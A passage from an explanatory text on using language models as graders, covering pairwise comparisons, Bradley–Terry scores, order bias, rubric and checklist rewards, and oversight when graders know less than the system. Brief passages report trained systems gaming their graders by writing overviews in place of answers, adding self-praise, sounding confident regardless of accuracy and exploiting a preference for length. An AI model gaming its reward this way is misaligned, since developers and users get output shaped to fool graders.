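Suppose a language model compares three reports ten times per pair and always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each report wins 10 of its 20 comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three a score of zero and predicts an even chance for every pair, even though the language model's answer for each pair never changed. Each score has a standard error of 0.45 logits. With 100 comparisons per pair, the scores are still zero, but the standard error falls to 0.14. The smaller error suggests stronger evidence that the reports are equal, but the results show only that the language model's preferences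 are cyclic.

Cycles do more damage when the supervisor collects only some of the pairs. Suppose the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Comparing A with B and B with C puts A first, but comparing B with C and C with A puts B first, so the ranking depends on which pairs the software happened to draw. Results against a single fixed opponent can mislead for the same reason, so *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends tournaments with many opponents. Rewording the prompt seems to help little. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier researchers tried six versions and got only limited improvement.

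*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of all groups of three items form a cycle. Choosing winners at random would produce cycles in 25% of groups on average. When models judged how engaging chatbot replies were, the reported average was 44%. Cycles alone can't account for that, since six replies form 20 groups of three, of which at most eight (40%) can be cycles. The figure must therefore also include pairs whose winner depended on the order in which the replies were shown. The models' judgments of which replies were engaging showed almost no consistency.

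Contradictions also affect whether the supervisor should use more than wins and losses. Many open models can report a probability, such as 0.9 for a clear win and 0.6 for a narrow one, and the Bradley–Terry model can use those numbers in place of wins and losses. The probabilities add information when they are consistent with each other, but when they conflict, a few overconfident ones can distort the scores. When Qian and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to rank news summaries for coherence, the correlation with human scores was 0.514 using only wins and losses but 0.448 using the probabilities.

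### Asking in both orders

The simplest remedy for order bias is to ask twice:

1. Show the model report A first. Suppose it gives A an 80% chance of being better.
2. Show report B first. Suppose it now gives B a 60% chance, which leaves A with 40%.
3. Average the two figures for A, which gives 60%.

If the model names only a winner, the supervisor can count two contradictory answers as a tie, or half a win for each report. The two answers should count as one comparison, since they come from the same grader and the same pair.

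Shibata and Miyamura found that asking about each pair a second time, with the essays in reverse order, mostly helped models with a strong order bias. It raised Mistral-7B's agreement with human scores on the English-test essays from 0.510 to 0.536 but made almost no difference for GPT-4o. They had already randomized the order within pairs, so each essay came first about as often as second, and much of the bias would have averaged out without the second question.

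Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, describe a correction that needs no extra calls. It treats the first position like playing at home in football. If A comes first, the Bradley–Terry equation becomes

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = S(A) − S(B) + H

where H is the advantage of coming first. Software estimates H along with the scores. If H is 0.69, the first of two equally good reports wins two times out of three. This works if the advantage is about the same for every pair. Asking twice is safer when it varies, and at these prices the extra calls rarely matter.

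### Weighting several models

Several models provide more independent evidence than one model asked several times, but some models are much better graders than others. Qian and colleagues developed a version of the Bradley–Terry model, called BT-σ, that estimates how far to trust each one without any human scores:

1. Every model compares the same pairs in both orders, and the researchers average its two probabilities.
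2. Each model gets its own number, σ, which describes how sharply it responds to differences in quality:

   ln( P / (1 − P) ) = (S(A) − S(B)) / σ

3. Software finds the scores and the values of σ that together best fit all the probabilities.

A model with a small σ gives clear, consistent verdicts. If two reports are 1 logit apart, a model with a σ of 0.5 has an 88% chance of picking the better one, while a model with a σ of 2 has only a 62% chance. The model with the smaller σ has more influence on the scores. If a model's verdicts contradict each other, no single ranking fits them well, so the model gets a large σ and little influence.

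Qian and colleagues tested this with eight small open models on 100 news articles, each with 16 summaries. The average correlation with human scores was 0.494 when all the models counted equally and 0.505 with BT-σ. The gain is small, and the best single model reached 0.504 alone. However, picking out that model would require human scores, and BT-σ largely identified the better models without them. Models with a smaller σ tended to agree better with people (a correlation of 0.72) and had fewer cycles (a correlation of 0.90).

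A consistent model can still be inaccurate. A model that always picks the longer report never creates a cycle, because length puts the reports in order. BT-σ would give such a model a small σ and a strong influence on the scores. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting doesn't remove a bias shared by most of the models. The method also needs the models' probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

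### Combining scores with comparisons

If scoring and comparison make different errors, using both might cancel some of them. Fathullah and Gales add each item's direct score to the Bradley–Terry fit. Suppose the model gives a report a 20% chance of deserving 6, a 60% chance of 7 and a 20% chance of 8. The average is 7 and the variance is 0.4. The software moves the report's fitted score towards that average. It moves the score further when the variance is small, and barely at all when the model spreads its probability across scores from 3 to 9.

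On the same news summaries, this raised the correlation with human scores from 0.423 to 0.432. It required 16 extra calls per article, on top of 240 for the comparisons. Huang and Zhou averaged direct ratings and Elo scores for the full set of papers, and the correlation rose from 0.204 to 0.211, a difference that could be chance. Adding direct scores takes little extra computation, but the gain has been small in both cases so far. Direct scores may be more useful for placement, since a rubric score, unlike comparisons, can show that a whole batch is poor.

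### Checking a model grader against people

A panel of models can agree on the wrong answer. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, had 17 models choose between two answers to exam questions whose correct answers were known. The majority was wrong 23% of the time. If 17 graders made independent mistakes and each was right 70% of the time, the majority would be wrong only about 4% of the time. Models often learn from similar text and similar human preferences, so they are likely to share mistakes.

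Ba and colleagues combine three warning signs to identify doubtful verdicts without human labels: how close the panel's overall preference is to even, how poorly each model's confidence matches the prediction from the other models, and how much the verdicts change when the order or the wording of the instructions changes. In the half of the exam questions with the lowest combined risk, the majority was wrong 6.2% of the time. A simpler measure of uncertainty did nearly as well, at 7.9%. On ordinary chatbot conversations, where one user's preference served as the right answer, the error rate was 34% overall and 19.5% in the safer half. The supervisor could use such a score to send the riskiest pairs to her experts first.

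She should judge the model against how well her experts agree with each other, since no grader can match every expert when the experts differ. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, applied this standard to 130 recordings of people speaking English as a second language. About 80 trained raters had scored each recording for fluency. Uehara combined a language model's score for the transcript with measures such as speed and pauses, and the combined score had a correlation of 0.818 with the raters' average. The median rater's correlation was 0.73, and the combined score did better than 81% of the raters. The speech measures alone reached 0.764, so the language model contributed only part of the result. The study used absolute grading, but the same check works for comparisons.

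For her reports, the supervisor could have two experts and the model each compare the same 100 random pairs, which takes each expert about six hours. If the experts agree on 75 pairs and the model agrees with each expert on about 72, the model is nearly as good as another expert, within a margin of several pairs. She should also check the pairs where the experts chose the shorter report separately. If the model agrees with the experts on only half of those pairs but on most of the rest, it is probably rewarding length.

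## Using comparisons and rubrics to train and check AI systems

So far the supervisor has wanted scores for 100 particular reports. A developer who trains an AI system on grades needs a score for every answer the system writes during training, which is far more answers than any expert will read. That score is the reward, and training makes answers with a high reward more likely. Developers can get the reward from comparisons or from rubrics.

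### Rewards from comparisons

The developer first has graders choose between two answers to each prompt. The developer then uses these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training uses the Bradley–Terry equation, with the network's numbers in place of fitted scores. If the network gives 1.2 to the chosen answer and 0.4 to the rejected one, the equation gives a 69% probability for the grader's choice. Training adjusts the network to make the graders' actual choices as likely as possible.

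In the preference data used to train reward models, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a chatbot leaderboard that had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 systems, or over 26,000 per system. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would be useless on the preference data, because every answer would be either unbeaten or winless.

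A reward model can learn from one comparison per answer because it learns which features of a text go with winning, rather than estimating a separate score for each answer. A comparison of two answers about pumps therefore also changes the reward for an answer about valves. Graders' random mistakes tend to average out over thousands of pairs, but a habit they share, such as preferring longer answers, becomes part of the reward for every future answer. The developer can't compute a useful scale separation reliability (SSR) from one comparison per answer. Instead, developers usually check how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher reward in pairs left out of its training.

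### Rewards from rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward like this:

1. A language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt, usually with a good reference answer to work from.
2. The system in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
3. A model grader checks every answer against every item and records 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.
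4. Software adds up the weights of the items met and divides by the total weight.

Essential items have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a safety report is scored on two essential items, one important item and one optional item, and misses one of the essential items. Its reward is the weight of the items it meets divided by the total weight, which is (1 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 3, or 0.67.

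The rubric totals of two answers determine which one wins, but, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a preference doesn't show which criteria an answer met. Rubrics can also require fewer judgments when each prompt has many answers. Sixteen answers need 16 gradings but form 120 pairs, though a developer need not compare them all. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which tried both methods on software agents, found rubric grading less expensive, but dependent on how complete the rubric was.

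However, a rubric's fixed standard can disappear during training. Gunjal and colleagues use a common training algorithm called GRPO, which takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for all answers to the same prompt, and divides by the spread of those rewards. If four reports score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, training reinforces the best one as much as the best of four that score 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. It therefore reinforces a dangerous report if the other three are worse. To use the fixed standard, the developer has to apply it separately, for example by discarding prompts on which every answer fails.

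### Results from training

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark scored with doctors' rubrics.

| What the model grader used to rate answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
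| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Ratings made with a rubric were clearly better than unaided ratings, but a reference answer alone gave about two-thirds of the largest gain. In all three rubric rows, the grader read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. This generally worked better than adding up scores for the individual items. The rubric seems to have helped mainly by telling the grader what to look for.

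The experiment does not show whether rubrics work better than comparisons, because it did not test rubrics against a reward model trained on preferences. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which may favour a system trained with rubrics. The relative gain over unaided ratings was up to 31% on HealthBench, but at most 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared checklists with reward models more directly. They generated checklists for 130,000 user instructions. A larger model scored each answer 25 times on each item, and small programs checked items such as the presence of a keyword. In each pair, the answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred one. They then trained a version of the same small model directly on these pairs. For comparison, they used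 two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to pick the preferred answers instead.

| Who picked the preferred answer | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Model grader, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
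| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists did best on the first three tests, which measure whether answers meet explicit requirements. Skywork did best on the last two, which measure general helpfulness, and led by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The title is therefore too strong. Checklists are better when an instruction can be split into requirements, which fits the earlier evidence that rubrics work best when somebody can say what earns a point.

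Skywork was also much better than checklists at predicting which answer people prefer. On hard chat examples, it was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for checklists. Yet the system trained with it did worse on all three tests of explicit requirements, so accuracy on held-out pairs isn't enough to choose a reward. Checklists also require a lot of computation, since scoring took about four days on eight high-end processors. They can also be gamed. In early runs, the system sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, until the researchers added a general requirement to address the request directly.

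Comparisons can help write the rubric. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, started with rubrics written by people. At each training step, a model compared eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current system and one from an earlier version, and turned the differences into new criteria. This catches faults that nobody foresaw, such as self-praise added to impress the grader.

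On AlpacaEval, a model grader compares each answer with one from a fixed reference system. The last column shows the share of wins, adjusted for answer length.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval wins | Wins adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Overall score from a model grader | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
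| The same, plus criteria drawn from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers beat criteria drawn from single answers by 6.9 percentage points, which supports using comparisons. But training raised the win rate by 25 points before adjusting for answer length and only 2.2 points after. With the human rubrics alone, a gain of 16.4 points became a slight loss. Rezaei and colleagues present the adjusted figures as evidence of better answers, but those figures show only a small improvement. On expert science questions, criteria from pairs gave a win rate of 61.0% or 56.5%, depending on which earlier version of the model supplied the second answer, compared with 57.1% for criteria from single answers.

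Other projects mix the two methods further. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses preferences to train both a model that writes rubrics and a model that applies them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a grader compare answers using criteria adapted to each pair.

### When the better answer is still unacceptable

A reward model learns only from differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that such a model is "not an absolute measurement device". Only the gaps between rewards matter, as with fitted scores, so no reward value by itself shows that an output is good enough.

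This causes trouble when a developer has the system write many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If all of them are bad, the user gets the least bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose a third choice for graders, which is to reject both answers. Rejection gets a fixed reward of zero, and the reward of any other answer is

R(A) = ln( share choosing A / share rejecting both )

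Suppose 30% of experts choose report A, 10% choose report B and 60% reject both. A beats B by 3 to 1, but its reward is ln(0.3 / 0.6), or −0.69, and B's is −1.79. Both rewards are below zero, so neither report is acceptable. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset, also let graders mark both answers as invalid but left those cases out of training, which discarded the information that sets the zero point.

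Even a fixed zero point becomes less safe as the number of answers grows. Suppose a reward model wrongly passes 5% of bad answers, and its errors are independent. If the system writes 32 bad answers, the chance that at least one passes is 81%. Rho and Lee therefore raise the pass mark for larger numbers of answers. They tested this on a small model that completed film reviews. Software did the grading, and a review was acceptable if it was positive. Picking the best of 32 answers produced 210 false acceptances, twice as many as taking a single answer. With a raised pass mark and two batches of 16, the number fell to 63, and average quality hardly dropped. Film reviews are an easy case because software can recognise a positive one.

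The supervisor can set a pass mark for her own reports using anchor items, whose standard she already knows. If specialists check some old reports thoroughly and find five that are only just acceptable, she can mix these into the comparisons and pass every new report that scores above their average. If each anchor appears in 20 comparisons, the five add 50 comparisons, or about three hours. The specialists' work takes longer, at 20 hours if each report takes four hours (an invented figure).

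Anchors also have errors, which affect every decision in the same direction. With a true spread of 1 logit, the average of five anchors has a standard error of about 0.24 logits. If the correct pass mark is 1 logit below average, 16 reports in 100 should fail, but an error of 0.24 logits would cause 11 or 22 to fail, depending on its direction. Comparing the new reports more times would not correct this error.

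Some evaluations save effort by comparing every item with a single anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of anchor matters as much as the choice of model grader. A middling anchor helps because, by the information formula, an anchor 2.5 logits above a typical report gives less than a third as much information per comparison as an anchor of the same quality as the report. A pass mark is often far from the middle, so the supervisor may need anchors near the pass mark to decide which reports pass, and comparisons between new reports to rank them.

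Showing a grader examples with known scores does not guarantee good ratings either. Huang and Zhou attribute the poor results of their anchor ratings to the three example papers shown each time. They used only papers on which all reviewers agreed, and none of those scored above 8. The average score of the three examples also varied much less from paper to paper than the scores the model had to predict.

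Graders can apply a standard differently even when the rubric spells it out. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three model graders scored nine AI systems on 178 real requests from scientists. A score of 8 out of 10 meant work that a scientist would accept with minor edits. Depending on the grader, zero, one or two systems averaged at least 8. The graders ranked the systems much more consistently, though they disagreed about first place. A developer who wants to release only systems that meet this standard would need to calibrate each grader against scientists' own decisions about what work to accept.

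### Graders less able than the system

Scalable oversight is hardest when the system has more expertise than its graders. If none of the graders can check the chemistry in a report, they have to judge it by visible features such as length, layout and confidence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in ordinary preference data, graders may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

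Reliability cannot reveal this, because it counts a shared error as a real difference between items. Suppose a report's score depends on its quality, a taste for length that all the graders share, and random error. If length is unrelated to quality, the variances add up:

| Source of variance | Experts | Weaker graders | Weaker graders, four times the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4 | 1 | 1 |
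| Shared taste for length | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Random error | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Reliability | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Share of variance due to quality | 67% | 17% | 19% |

The experts and the weaker graders have the same reliability. Making four times as many comparisons raises that reliability to 0.95, but quality still accounts for less than a fifth of the variance.

Training can make such a shortcut less reliable. Suppose confident answers are right 70% of the time at first, so graders who choose the more confident answer do fairly well. A system trained on their choices learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. Graders then can't use confidence to judge which answer is right, although they may agree with each other as often as before.

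Detecting this requires testing the graders on items whose quality is known by other means. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests model graders this way, using 16 AI systems from late 2025 and early 2026 whose ability was measured on hard problems. The graders saw only correct solutions to easier problems, so they had to infer ability from how each system had worked. They either scored each solution separately or compared it with solutions by systems from the previous half-year.

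Predictions from comparisons had an average squared error of 0.26, against 1.01 for separate scores. Guessing that each new system was as able as the average older one gave an error of about 1.4, and the separate scores were not significantly better than that guess. Hiding the systems' reasoning from the graders made the comparison error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science.

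Comparisons were less reliable when a new system was much more able than its predecessors, which is when a supervisor would most want a warning. Graders from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and worked through problems at length before answering. In mathematics and science, comparisons did no better than the simple guess in four of the ten periods tested.

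A more capable grader isn't always a better scorer. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a stronger and a weaker model judged descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing, where the reward was known. Both compared descriptions more accurately than they scored them. The stronger model was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the weaker one at comparing but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring. It gave so many 0s and 9s that half of the pairs built from its scores within a given stage of training were ties. Some apparent errors may not have been errors, because the hand-written reward included details that the graders' instructions did not mention.

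Comparison can be more reliable than scoring and still be unreliable. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports that comparisons had 4.5 times less noise than scores, but the scores had almost no relation to expert judgements. When two answers were one quality level apart, comparisons identified the better one only 55.1% of the time, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing with three judgements on each of 288 pairs.

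All of these graders were models, and people without expertise may make different mistakes. The supervisor could test her own graders with planted errors, as suggested earlier. If they choose the version without the error only slightly more than half the time, no number of comparisons will make their scores useful for judging accuracy.

### Choosing pairs for training and for leaderboards

Developers rarely draw training pairs at random. Viswanathan and colleagues kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one checklist item. Another common method is to have the system write several answers, then pair the best with either the worst or a random one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that the choice of losing answer affects the reward a model learns, even when the winning answer is the same. Best-against-worst pairs are easy to judge, so their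 labels are likely to be right. But they may teach the reward model less about choosing between two good answers, which it must do later in training.

Choosing training pairs with large score gaps can also select for scoring errors. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two models judge advice on two traits. When the models scored each piece separately, they agreed on which piece ranked higher in 74.6% of pairs. The researchers then built training pairs from one model's scores, keeping only those with a clear winner on both traits. The other model agreed with just 47% to 53% of these, compared with 87% to 90% of pairs built from direct comparisons. An unusually high score is often partly luck, so an answer that one grader puts far ahead may not score as well with another. The result doesn't apply to every quality, since separate scores were already more reliable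 for the general quality of the advice. It also measures only agreement between two models, which could both be wrong.

Software can choose which kind of judgement to ask for, as well as which pair to compare. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons to find the best few items on a small budget. Ratings sort the good from the bad early on, and comparisons then separate the leading candidates. The software concentrates on items close to the cut-off, and it beat the existing methods in simulations. Ratings, unlike comparisons, carry information about the average quality of the whole set, so the first version of the software gave them too much weight. The average helps to decide whether any of the ten best reports is acceptable, but it does not help to find those ten.

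Leaderboards pose a different risk, which is that voters' shared tastes can bias the scores. With 26,000 matches per system and about 0.2 units of information in each, a score has a standard error of roughly 0.014 logits. Luck has almost averaged out by then, so adaptive pairing has little room to inflate reliability, but more matches don't remove a bias that voters share. If voters' liking for long answers adds 0.2 logits to a system's score, the system wins 55% of its matches against an equally good opponent, and the bias is 14 times the standard error. Luck matters more for a new system with only 50 matches, whose standard error is nearer 0.3 logits. If the software keeps pairing it with opponents of similar estimated strength, lucky early wins can distort its score.

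The SSR gave exam researchers misleading results when each item had few comparisons and pairs were chosen adaptively. Both conditions also occur in AI grading. Huang and Zhou checked how stable their Elo ratings were by comparing two numbers of matches per paper, but report that they had no such check for their Swiss tournament. Anyone who publishes a reliability figure for an adaptive leaderboard or an adaptively chosen set of preferences could also publish the figure from the coin-toss run described earlier, which would need no model calls.
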